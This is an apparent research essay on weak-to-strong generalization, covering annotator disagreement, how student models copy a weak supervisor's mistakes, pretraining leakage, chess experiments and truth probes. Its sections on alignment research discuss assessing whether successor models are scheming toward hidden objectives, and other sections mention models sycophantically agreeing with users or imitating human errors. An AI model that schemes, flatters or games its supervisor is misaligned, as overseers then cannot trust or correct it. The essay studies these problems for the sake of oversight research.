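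Three raters is a small panel. Some of their disagreement would matter less in reward modelling, which depends only on which of two replies is better. A rater who marks everything a point lower than a colleague still ranks the replies the same way. This does not help with ratings on the limits of an AI, where a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 offers hardly any basis for preferring one to another.

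### Whether one correct label exists

In his examples of fuzzy tasks, Leike assumes that each question has a true answer, even if the supervisor cannot determine it. The studies of harm suggest that only some disputed questions have one.

People are sometimes wrong by the standard they agreed to apply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human annotators disagreed with most of a group of AI models about the user's intent. The annotators had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when their task was to check it against the definition of non-violent crime. Many made the same mistake, so adding annotators would not have removed this shared bias from the answer key, but someone could correct the key by checking it against the written definition.

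The psychiatrists' conflict has no such solution. Both standards are defensible, and each psychiatrist applied one consistently. A written rule could make the labels agree by picking one standard, but the dispute is over which standard to pick. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about demographic groups. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a single label can reflect one group's view of harm even if nobody decided that it should.

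In the worked example, the two keys that gave PGRs of 2/3 and 0 could then belong to two groups of careful people with different values, and nobody could say which PGR was the real one. An experimenter can still choose a target, such as "what a majority of this group would say" or "what follows from this written policy", and measure PGR against it. This would validly measure how well weak supervision conveys that group's view or that policy, but not how well it conveys what is harmful, unless one accepts that the group or the policy is right about harm.

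Calculating PGR separately for each group of annotators and reporting the range would be better. This requires datasets that keep each person's labels, and many do not. Jha tried four well-known preference datasets and could use only two. Of the other two, one had a single annotator per conversation and the other had only combined scores.

Researchers often avoid the problem by discarding disputed questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on strong preferences because the slight ones were too inconsistent. Li and colleagues complain that safety datasets generally contain too many obvious cases, such as graphic violence set against harmless requests. A test like that gives a dependable PGR, but it is more like a chess test. A student that does well on it may have learned to recognise obvious harm, which the supervisor could probably recognise too. People most need help with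 borderline requests.

### Judging research about alignment

Disputes about harm are visible because annotators give different answers, but when experts agree on a wrong judgment of research quality, the error is harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that judging the evidence about whether an AI system is safe is one of the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

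Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. Each round has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that people are likely to get two of the judgements in that assessment wrong.

One question is how much a measurement reveals about the property of interest. Nobody can safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious damage, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to decide how far the results apply to the powerful model.

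The other judgement is how to combine many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. In one of their examples, ten papers each offer evidence that a model is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, if each paper independently had a 10% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead only once in ten billion cases. If instead the only risk was a 10% chance that the shared theory was false, all ten would mislead one time in ten. A reader who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even after checking every paper and finding no mistakes.

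Scientists make such mistakes in every field and usually correct them later, as physicists did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues point out that later correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, the release of a dangerous system could be what reveals that an assessment was too optimistic.

Suppose a weak-to-strong experiment on these judgements used the verdicts of a panel of alignment researchers as the answer key. If the panel failed to notice that ten papers shared an assumption, a student model that did notice would lose marks, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) could be too low. PGR could also be too high, because a student could gain marks by learning which arguments the panel finds convincing.

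Leike was more hopeful in 2023, arguing that alignment research, like most work, is easier to evaluate than to produce. A reviewer may struggle to find a bug in a large program but can quickly check one that a person or another AI system has pointed out. By extension, reviewers could accept research if nobody can point out a flaw that they can confirm.

The two positions are partly compatible, since evaluation can be easier than research and still be unreliable. Leike's argument is convincing for errors confined to one place, such as a bug or a badly designed control. It is weaker for combining evidence, because if a critic says that ten papers are less independent than they look, the reviewer has no specific mistake to confirm and must make another judgement of the same kind.

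### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well

Weak-to-strong results can be meaningful even where answers are not exact. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among them, and they attribute language models' skill at it largely to training on similar tasks with human feedback or the models' own critiques.

For PGR, the important property of a task is whether the judges' errors are unrelated to the models' errors. If they are unrelated, using several judges per item gives nearly the same PGR as a perfect answer key. The key for an experiment on well-judged writing could then be about as trustworthy as the key for one on chess.

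It is less clear how many tasks qualify. The two experts in MultiPref gave different labels on 50.1% of all pairs, even though everyday chat replies seem easy to judge. When Jha grouped the pairs by the difference in quality between the two models, experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often for the widest gaps (51.4%) as for the narrowest (48.1%). This suggests that the disagreement goes beyond close calls, though it is not decisive, because a weak model sometimes writes the better reply.

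Researchers can also create exact answers for a fuzzy task. Leike described a method in which a person or an AI system inserts a subtle flaw into a model's response. The researchers then know which version is worse, even when the flaw is hard to spot. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a language model.

Pairs of this kind could serve as the test in a weak-to-strong experiment, with the unflawed version as the correct answer. The answer key would identify the inserted flaw exactly but would not cover any other flaws. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a model might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw, in which case a high PGR would reflect skill at spotting edits.

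Bowkis and colleagues propose two other sources of known answers. One is a task that an expert can judge easily but a layperson cannot. The expert's judgement then serves as the answer key in an experiment with lay supervisors. Experts can disagree, as the psychiatrists did, so their agreement would need checking first.

Another source of answers is research finished after the model's training data ends, which provides answers that experts lacked at the time. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have marked a student wrong for doubting the aether, though the student would be right according to a key written after 1905. Such a key avoids the panel's shared mistakes, but it covers only questions that researchers have since settled, and these may be the ones that were easiest to test.

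## The supervisor's mistakes

The student trains only on the supervisor's labels, so mistakes in them change what it learns, whereas mistakes in an answer key distort only the score that researchers give it. The pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters as much as their number.

Suppose two supervisors each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so about 70% of its labels are right in any large group of similar questions. A student that treats similar questions alike will therefore settle on the right answer for the group. The second supervisor gets the longest 30% of the questions wrong and the rest right. A student can learn to reverse its answer whenever a question is long. It will then match its training labels perfectly and score 70%, the same as its supervisor. The second supervisor's mistakes are simulatable errors, meaning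 they are regular enough for the student to learn and reproduce.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained linear probes on these lists, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. A supervisor probe could use only the first part of each list, while the student probe could use all of it. The student could therefore imitate any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

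The student barely improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the mistakes. The researchers then made a second set of labels by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels.

In a third version, the researchers combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers per question. The student averaged away the noise and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

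Error patterns mattered on other language datasets too. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. They flipped answers at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on questions where a strong model trained on correct answers was very sure or very unsure. PGR varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much earlier in training than they did a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

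In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards the student for trusting its own answers had raised PGR to around 0.8 on the original tasks, but with it PGR reached only 0.046 here. Although this is a worst case, since no real supervisor writes its verdict into the question, it shows that easy imitation can wipe out almost all of the gain.

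### How often students copy their supervisors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students in the main experiment gave the same answer as their supervisors. In all three settings (language tasks, chess and reward modelling), agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students were copying some of their mistakes.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less in all three settings, even though they have more capacity to fit its labels. On the language tasks, agreement fell most steeply on questions the supervisor had answered wrongly. Large pretrained models seem to have trouble learning the mistakes of small ones, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

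A student that rejects its supervisor's wrong label on a two-way question must give the right answer, but in chess it may choose another wrong move. Suppose a supervisor solves 60 of 100 problems, and the student repeats 54 of those correct answers and rejects half of the 40 wrong ones. On two-way questions, the student would score 54 + 20 = 74. On chess puzzles, if it found the right move in only 4 of the 20 cases where it rejected a wrong one, it would score 58, below the supervisor's 60. This may partly explain why larger chess students agreed less with their supervisors without recovering more of the performance gap.

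Burns and colleagues warn that the fall in agreement may not last. Their students had not been trained to predict a smaller model's answers, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, especially if they train on human text as current ones do. A superhuman model trained on human labels could then learn to give the answer a person would, even where it could give a better one. The researchers think this difference may inflate today's results.

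### When disagreement means improvement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor. They call this disagreement the misfit and measure it as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs.

The proof assumes that the student picks, from all the functions it could learn, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. It also assumes that this set of functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if fine-tuning adjusts only the model's last linear layer. Finally, the proof assumes that the student could learn the function that gives the correct answers.

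The argument is geometric. Treat each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. Training moves the student to the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the correct answers must meet at a right angle or wider, because otherwise a small step towards the correct answers would bring the student closer to the supervisor, and it would not have been at the nearest point. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

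supervisor's error ≥ student's error + misfit

As an invented example, suppose the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the correct answers are at (0, 0). A supervisor at (3, 4) has a squared error of 25. The student lands on the nearest point on the axis, (3, 0), so its squared error is 9 and the misfit is 16. It has lost the vertical part of the supervisor's error but kept the horizontal part. A supervisor at (5, 0) also has a squared error of 25, but the student copies it exactly and doesn't improve on it. With a supervisor at (0, 5), the student lands on the correct answers.

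The result depends on the assumption about the correct answers. If both the supervisor and the correct answers were at (3, 4), the student would still move to (3, 0). The misfit would again be 16, but the student would now be worse than its supervisor by that amount. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues adds error terms to the inequality to cover students that can only get close to the correct answers and that train on limited data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to how researchers train language models.

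### When neighbouring examples correct a mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offer another explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can reproduce the mistake only by getting the neighbours wrong too. That would raise its training loss more than ignoring the bad label would.

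The theorem measures how well the two kinds of example are connected with a number c, which they call expansion. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples that the student answers correctly and consistently. The neighbours of that group must include a share of the wrongly labelled examples that is more than c times the group's share of the correctly labelled ones. Let α be the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and that does not stray too far from its labels, the bound is

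student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

With α = 0.2, d = 0.15 and c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, which is below the supervisor's 0.2. With c = 0.2 the bound is 0.29, so the student may not improve on the supervisor. The bound is looser if the student sometimes treats neighbouring inputs differently.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers. Among the reviews the rule labelled, the rule misclassified about 11% of the negative ones and the student about 4%. On positive reviews the student was no improvement, with an error rate of 35% against the rule's 33%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative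 reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, as the theory predicts, though two values are weak evidence.

Whether a student can simulate the supervisor's mistakes also depends on the student. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

### Theory and experiments with biased supervisors

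More recent work separates supervisors that are noisy from supervisors that are biased. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, proved that plain fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Pulling the student back towards its original behaviour doesn't solve this, because the original model is biased in a different way. If the labels are noisy but unbiased, plain fine-tuning gives the right answer on average and needs only more data. The result for biased supervisors is more pessimistic than Charikar and colleagues' because the student in this model can represent the supervisor's wrong function exactly, as it could with the supervisor at (5, 0) in the example above.

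Somerstep and colleagues give the example of a model learning to talk like a pirate. The weak supervisor, Falcon 7B, said in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on such answers, picked up the style but failed to supply rhymes for "instruct", which it had done easily before. The researchers proposed having the strong model rewrite the supervisor's answers before training on them. However, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, within its theoretical framework, both training directly on the original answers and this kind of rewriting fall short.

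*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that learn from unbalanced data. For example, a classifier of cows and camels may rely on the background, because most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts. The paper's theory compares the share of pictures that break this pattern in the supervisor's training data with their share in the data it labels for the student. When the two shares are equal, the theory predicts that the student will beat its supervisor given enough labels. When they differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory.

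The standard chess experiment is the favourable case because the supervisor trains on some puzzles and labels others from the same collection. People supervising a superhuman model would have learned to judge ordinary work but would have to judge work unlike any they had seen.

Other theoretical work shows how large the gain can be when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the supervisor. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's to about a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a different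 kind of network and found that with plentiful data the student corrects labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues also saw students improve and then get worse in language models.

Experiments on language models also suggest that the supervisor's mistakes must be judged relative to the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap, and found that gains from weak supervision depend heavily on the supervisor and student knowing different things.

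### What can be checked without an answer key

A developer can always measure how much a student disagrees with its supervisor, but it is harder to know whether the disagreement is an improvement. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) constructed an example with two possible worlds. The supervisors and students give the same answers in both worlds, but the correct answers differ. In one world, the first supervisor has a squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so training on the supervisor's labels did harm. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the training helped. Without any correct labels, no method can tell these worlds apart, however many unlabelled questions it has.

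Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve the problem either. Li and Cai show that disagreement between supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they all share, so comparison would miss a prejudice common to every rater. Having some correct labels does solve the problem. When the aim is to choose between supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on how complex the student is.

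Chess can supply those labels cheaply, so a researcher can test most of the assumptions behind the theory:

| What the theory needs | In chess | For judgements of harm or honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's mistakes, identified one by one | An engine can find nearly all of them | Someone must judge better than the supervisor |
| A student able to represent the correct answers | Training on correct moves shows how close it gets | Training on people's labels shows how well it learns their view |
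| Wrongly labelled examples with correctly labelled neighbours | An engine can check similar positions | Paraphrases are easy to make, but nobody knows which labels are wrong |
| The same mix of cases in the supervisor's training and its labelling | A random split of the puzzles ensures it | Doubtful when models produce work unlike anything people learned to judge |

The convexity assumption is as doubtful for games and puzzles as it is for alignment tasks, because it depends on how developers train the student. Full fine-tuning of a language model does not satisfy it in general.

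### Missed tactics and misplaced trust

A small supervisor misses a chess tactic because it cannot calculate far enough ahead. To copy that mistake, the student has to predict both that the supervisor will miss the tactic and which wrong move it will play. Pretraining does not obviously prepare a larger model to do this, which fits the finding that larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

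A human supervisor may be too easily convinced by confident prose. Confidence is a feature of the text, and a language model can probably recognise it well. If raters reward it consistently, the rule "prefer the more confident answer" is about as easy to learn as the one about long questions. A shared prejudice could be even easier to copy, because a model trained on human writing has probably seen it many times already. These are inferences from the controlled tests, none of which used people as supervisors.

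Some human mistakes are random, though. People who compare the same two replies a second time sometimes change their minds. A student can average away much of that inconsistency. Human labels therefore resemble those in the third SciQ test, which had random slips on top of regular mistakes. That test's result suggests the student would beat any individual rater's labels and end up near the raters' consistent view, including its prejudices. This could give a respectable PGR even if the student had not gone beyond human judgement.

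In a footnote to the essay *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh suggests, more hopefully, that the underlying structure of the data could be easier to learn than the labeller's biases. A student that already understands honesty well might find it simpler to label honest answers than to model each way people get them wrong. That seems plausible for complicated biases, but much less so for a fondness for confident prose. Ansh also suggests adding noise to the labels so that the student doesn't just simulate its overseer. When Burns and colleagues added noise to weak labels, their students copied the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end.

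Existing methods for spotting unreliable labels can miss consistent mistakes. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) estimates which labels to trust by querying the supervisor several times, but a biased person can give the same wrong answer every time. The paper lists annotator bias as something its method may not fully handle.

Burns and colleagues proposed testing the analogy directly by having third-graders supervise a strong model. In the other studies above, the biased supervisors were models or keyword rules. A useful next step would be to collect people's answers to trick questions in arithmetic or probability, where many people make the same mistake and the right answer is certain. Researchers could then train one student on those answers and another on equally accurate answers from a small model, and see which student copies more of its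 supervisor's mistakes.

Until someone runs such a comparison, the supervisor's mistakes are a reason to think that weak-to-strong results from games overstate how well human supervision would work. The size of the effect is unknown, and the SciQ tests are consistent with losing anywhere from a little of the gain to all of it. The bias comes mainly from using a small model as the supervisor, so experiments on language tasks with small-model supervisors have the same bias. It is harder to notice in chess, because a puzzle contains no confident prose for a supervisor to trust and little that could trigger prejudice.

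## What the student already knows

Burns and colleagues hope that weak labels only have to draw out what a student learned in pretraining. If so, a weak-to-strong result depends on how well the student already knows the task and how easily training can draw out that knowledge. Both may differ between a chess puzzle and a question about honesty.

### Drawing knowledge out

The simplest test of what a model already knows is to prompt it without fine-tuning, as Burns and colleagues did in a side experiment on seven language datasets, including science questions. Most of the models did badly, even with five correctly answered examples in the prompt. With five examples, the largest models rivalled fine-tuned models on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model science, so the largest models must have already known most of the answers.

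Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make a model's knowledge easier to extract from its internal activations, even though many of those labels are wrong. The same researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input, on correct answers to some of the language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. It was also more accurate than the weakly supervised model's own answers.

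*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of how this might work. In its simplified network, each input is a list of d numbers, and a task's reward depends on one hidden direction in that d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to an s-dimensional subspace that contains the direction, but the student still has to find it. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in this subspace, and the weak model scores them.

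They prove that the number of samples the student needs grows as s^1.5 and does not depend on d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the student needs about 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner without information about the smaller space would need at least about 10,000. However, the guaranteed error bound is never lower than the weak model's error, so the result is better at explaining why a student needs few labels than why it outperforms its supervisor. The proof also assumes that pretraining has found the right space, which is in doubt for alignment tasks.

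### Pretraining leakage

Pretraining leakage occurs when the student has already seen human-level answers to the task, or hints of them, in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the GPT-4 family saw science questions much like those in SciQ. A superhuman model may never see superhuman answers during pretraining. It may instead learn through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns in unlabelled data, and knowledge gained this way could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference "could cause our results to be overly optimistic".

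They also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text to which the model assigns high probability. They did not test this, but if they are right, the good prompting results are weak evidence about future models.

Leakage raises both the student's score and the strong ceiling, so it can raise or lower PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.3. If leakage adds 5 points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 11/25, or 0.44. If it adds 1 point to the student and 10 to the ceiling, PGR falls to 7/30, or 0.23. With the supervisor's score fixed, PGR rises whenever the student's gain divided by the ceiling's gain exceeds the original PGR. Burns and colleagues expect weak labels to elicit leaked knowledge more easily than other knowledge, in which case leakage inflates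 PGR.

### Chess before fine-tuning

Pretraining reveals less about the answers to chess puzzles than to science questions. The GPT-4 pretraining data contained chess games written as lists of moves, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle in the same format, so the models had already seen the format and a great deal of good human play. But the games also included blunders, and nothing in the records marked the best moves, which are the answers to the puzzles.

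The models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, and larger models solved more. But some students with much weaker supervisors did worse after fine-tuning than before. This would not happen if weak labels only showed a student which task to do, so poor labels can evidently suppress a student's knowledge as well as draw it out.

Correct labels can also fail to draw out skill if the puzzles are too easy. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by how people do on it. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

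A possible explanation comes from a much smaller model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model with 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from Lichess. It was trained only to predict the next character. Linear probes could read the contents of each square of the board from the model's activations with 99.6% accuracy. They could also tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for probes on a model with random weights. To predict the next move well, the model had apparently learned to estimate how good the players were.

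Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that random opening moves look like a weak player's, so by default the model predicted weak moves to follow, even though it could play better.

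If the GPT-4 models make a similar estimate, training on a weak supervisor's moves may push them towards weaker play. Nobody appears to have tested this. The open models that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used scored 0.0% on chess puzzles before training, so they had to learn at least the expected form of answer, and perhaps much of the skill, from the labels. The same puzzles can therefore test elicitation in one model and something closer to teaching in another.

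### A control without leaked answers

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues tested whether weak-to-strong generalization still occurs when the answers have not leaked into the student's earlier training. The supervisor, an early image-recognition network called AlexNet, labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted by category. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on top of each, using 40,000 labelled pictures, then tested it on 10,000 others.

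| Student | Supervisor | Student after weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model gained without seeing any answers. The PGRs are also similar to those on the language tasks, where the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. This makes it less likely that leakage produced most of the original results.

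However, the control covers only one supervisor and two students, and the categories are visible in the pictures. A network that groups similar-looking images can already largely separate cats from lorries before it is given any labels. It is less certain that a model would separate honest answers from answers that only sound honest.

### Whether models represent truth and harm

Language models have probably learned more about honesty and harm than about the best move in a chess position, because people write constantly about lies, cruelty and broken promises. Finding the best move takes calculation, and a model can track where every piece stands without having done that calculation.

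Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out such concepts without a supervisor. Their method labels a few examples at random, then goes through the rest one by one, choosing the label to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It also repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled true. It usually keeps a change only if the whole set of labels becomes more predictable and consistent. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

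This method did as well as training on correct labels at answering questions about common misconceptions and checking solutions to mathematics problems. It beat training on labels from individual crowd workers at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The test answers for that task were majority votes of four people, so the model had come closer to the human consensus without going beyond it. The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Compared with an assistant trained on human labels, it scored about the same on average, higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Claude reward model did the scoring, so the safety score is hard to treat as an independent measure.

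The method failed when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no basis for connecting good poetry with the sun, so it did no better than guessing. In Burns and colleagues' terms, the concept was not salient, meaning that training could not easily find it. A model can still have learned a concept that is not salient.

Researchers can look for concepts more directly with probes. A truth probe separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Researchers often score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about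 fictional worlds and widely accepted moral judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others, so a probe trained on definitions such as "a triangle has three sides" could also separate correct moral judgements from incorrect ones.

Such probes do not seem to rely on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of the statements instead of on activations, and found that these classifiers scored close to chance on most truth datasets.

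Other studies disagree about how well truth probes transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes on three smaller models generally failed on new tasks, and most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions. But in one test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on that same set. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 16 models and concluded that probes with only two classes, true and false, pick up signals that partly follow truth, rather than truth itself.

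Some of this disagreement comes from which layers and datasets researchers use to train the probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes from a model's early layers mislabeled negated statements, calling true ones false and false ones true, but that probes from the middle layers did not. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one dataset of misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised a Qwen model's score on science questions by 31 percentage points, but raised the scores of the much older GPT-2 models by at most 5.2 points. Capable models seem to hold a usable concept of truth, but a probe trained on a narrow set of questions may miss it. This is a reason for caution about weak labels from a narrow task, though probes are only a rough guide to what a student will learn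 from fine-tuning.

The evidence on harm is similar. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Researchers could change a model's judgement of harm by adjusting the first representation, but adjusting the second might not affect that judgement. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) extended this kind of test across languages and concluded that models fail in low-resource languages because they do not act on the harm they detect. Weak labels would suit that situation well, since the model already has the knowledge and only its behaviour has to change. But these tests use prompts that a benchmark has already sorted into harmful and harmless, so they are weaker evidence about borderline requests, on which people disagree.

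The reward-modelling result also counts against the hopeful view, because it suggests that weak labels may not draw out even a widely discussed concept. Pretraining text is full of opinions about helpful and unhelpful replies, yet plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap.

### Concepts that are easier to find than the truth

Even when a model represents truth, training may pick out something more salient. Ying and colleagues tested their narrow probes on cases in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and on cases in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The probes scored about 0.55 on both, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together did well everywhere, so the model did represent what the narrow probes missed.

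Training a pretrained model to be a chat assistant seems to make this worse. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattering answers in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in its chat version. Strong students in real use may therefore be harder to probe than the pretrained models in the 2023 experiments.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that a person's agreement is far more salient to the model. When the researchers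 asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

These experiments tested methods that use no labels for the target task, and weak labels might have ruled out some of the distractions. A supervisor who is usually right gives the student evidence that the labels track truth rather than political leaning. But that evidence is weaker when the labels fit both concepts. If a rater's labels agree with the truth 80% of the time and with the rater's own political views 95% of the time, the views explain the labels better and may also be easier for the student to find. Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations on tidy datasets may have been too optimistic, and chess puzzles are even tidier than those datasets.

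### Judgements that nobody has written down

Supervising a superhuman model would require judgements that no person has made, such as whether a plan too complicated for anyone to follow will hurt somebody. Pretraining text can't contain those judgements, but it contains a lot about what people say in roughly similar cases, so "what people would say" may be easier to draw out of the model than the correct judgement.

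An experiment by Wen and colleagues offers some hope. They asked models which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People were right 60% of the time, but a model trained on its own labels reached 80%, the same accuracy as training on correct labels. It had picked up patterns that human readers missed. This task is still easier than judging a superhuman plan, because the bloggers had recorded their own gender, and pretraining text contains many pieces of writing whose authors' gender is stated or obvious. The model could have learned from these examples how writing differs by gender, even if no reader had ever described the differences.

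Chess is closer to the alignment problem in one respect. The GPT-4 models had seen how good players play, and solving the puzzles required better moves than theirs. Researchers could use this to test whether a student learns to choose the best move or the most popular one. They would train it on positions where the two are the same, so that the labels fit both concepts equally well, and then test it on positions where an engine shows that the popular move is wrong. A student that kept choosing the popular move would have learned to predict what people would play.

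## Complete information and fixed rules

A chess puzzle contains everything that bears on its answer. If a student chooses the popular move over the best one, an engine can find the mistake from the position alone. A small model that labels puzzles as the supervisor has the same information, so when it labels one wrongly, it has failed to calculate far enough. The rules also don't change, so a label that is correct today will be correct next year.

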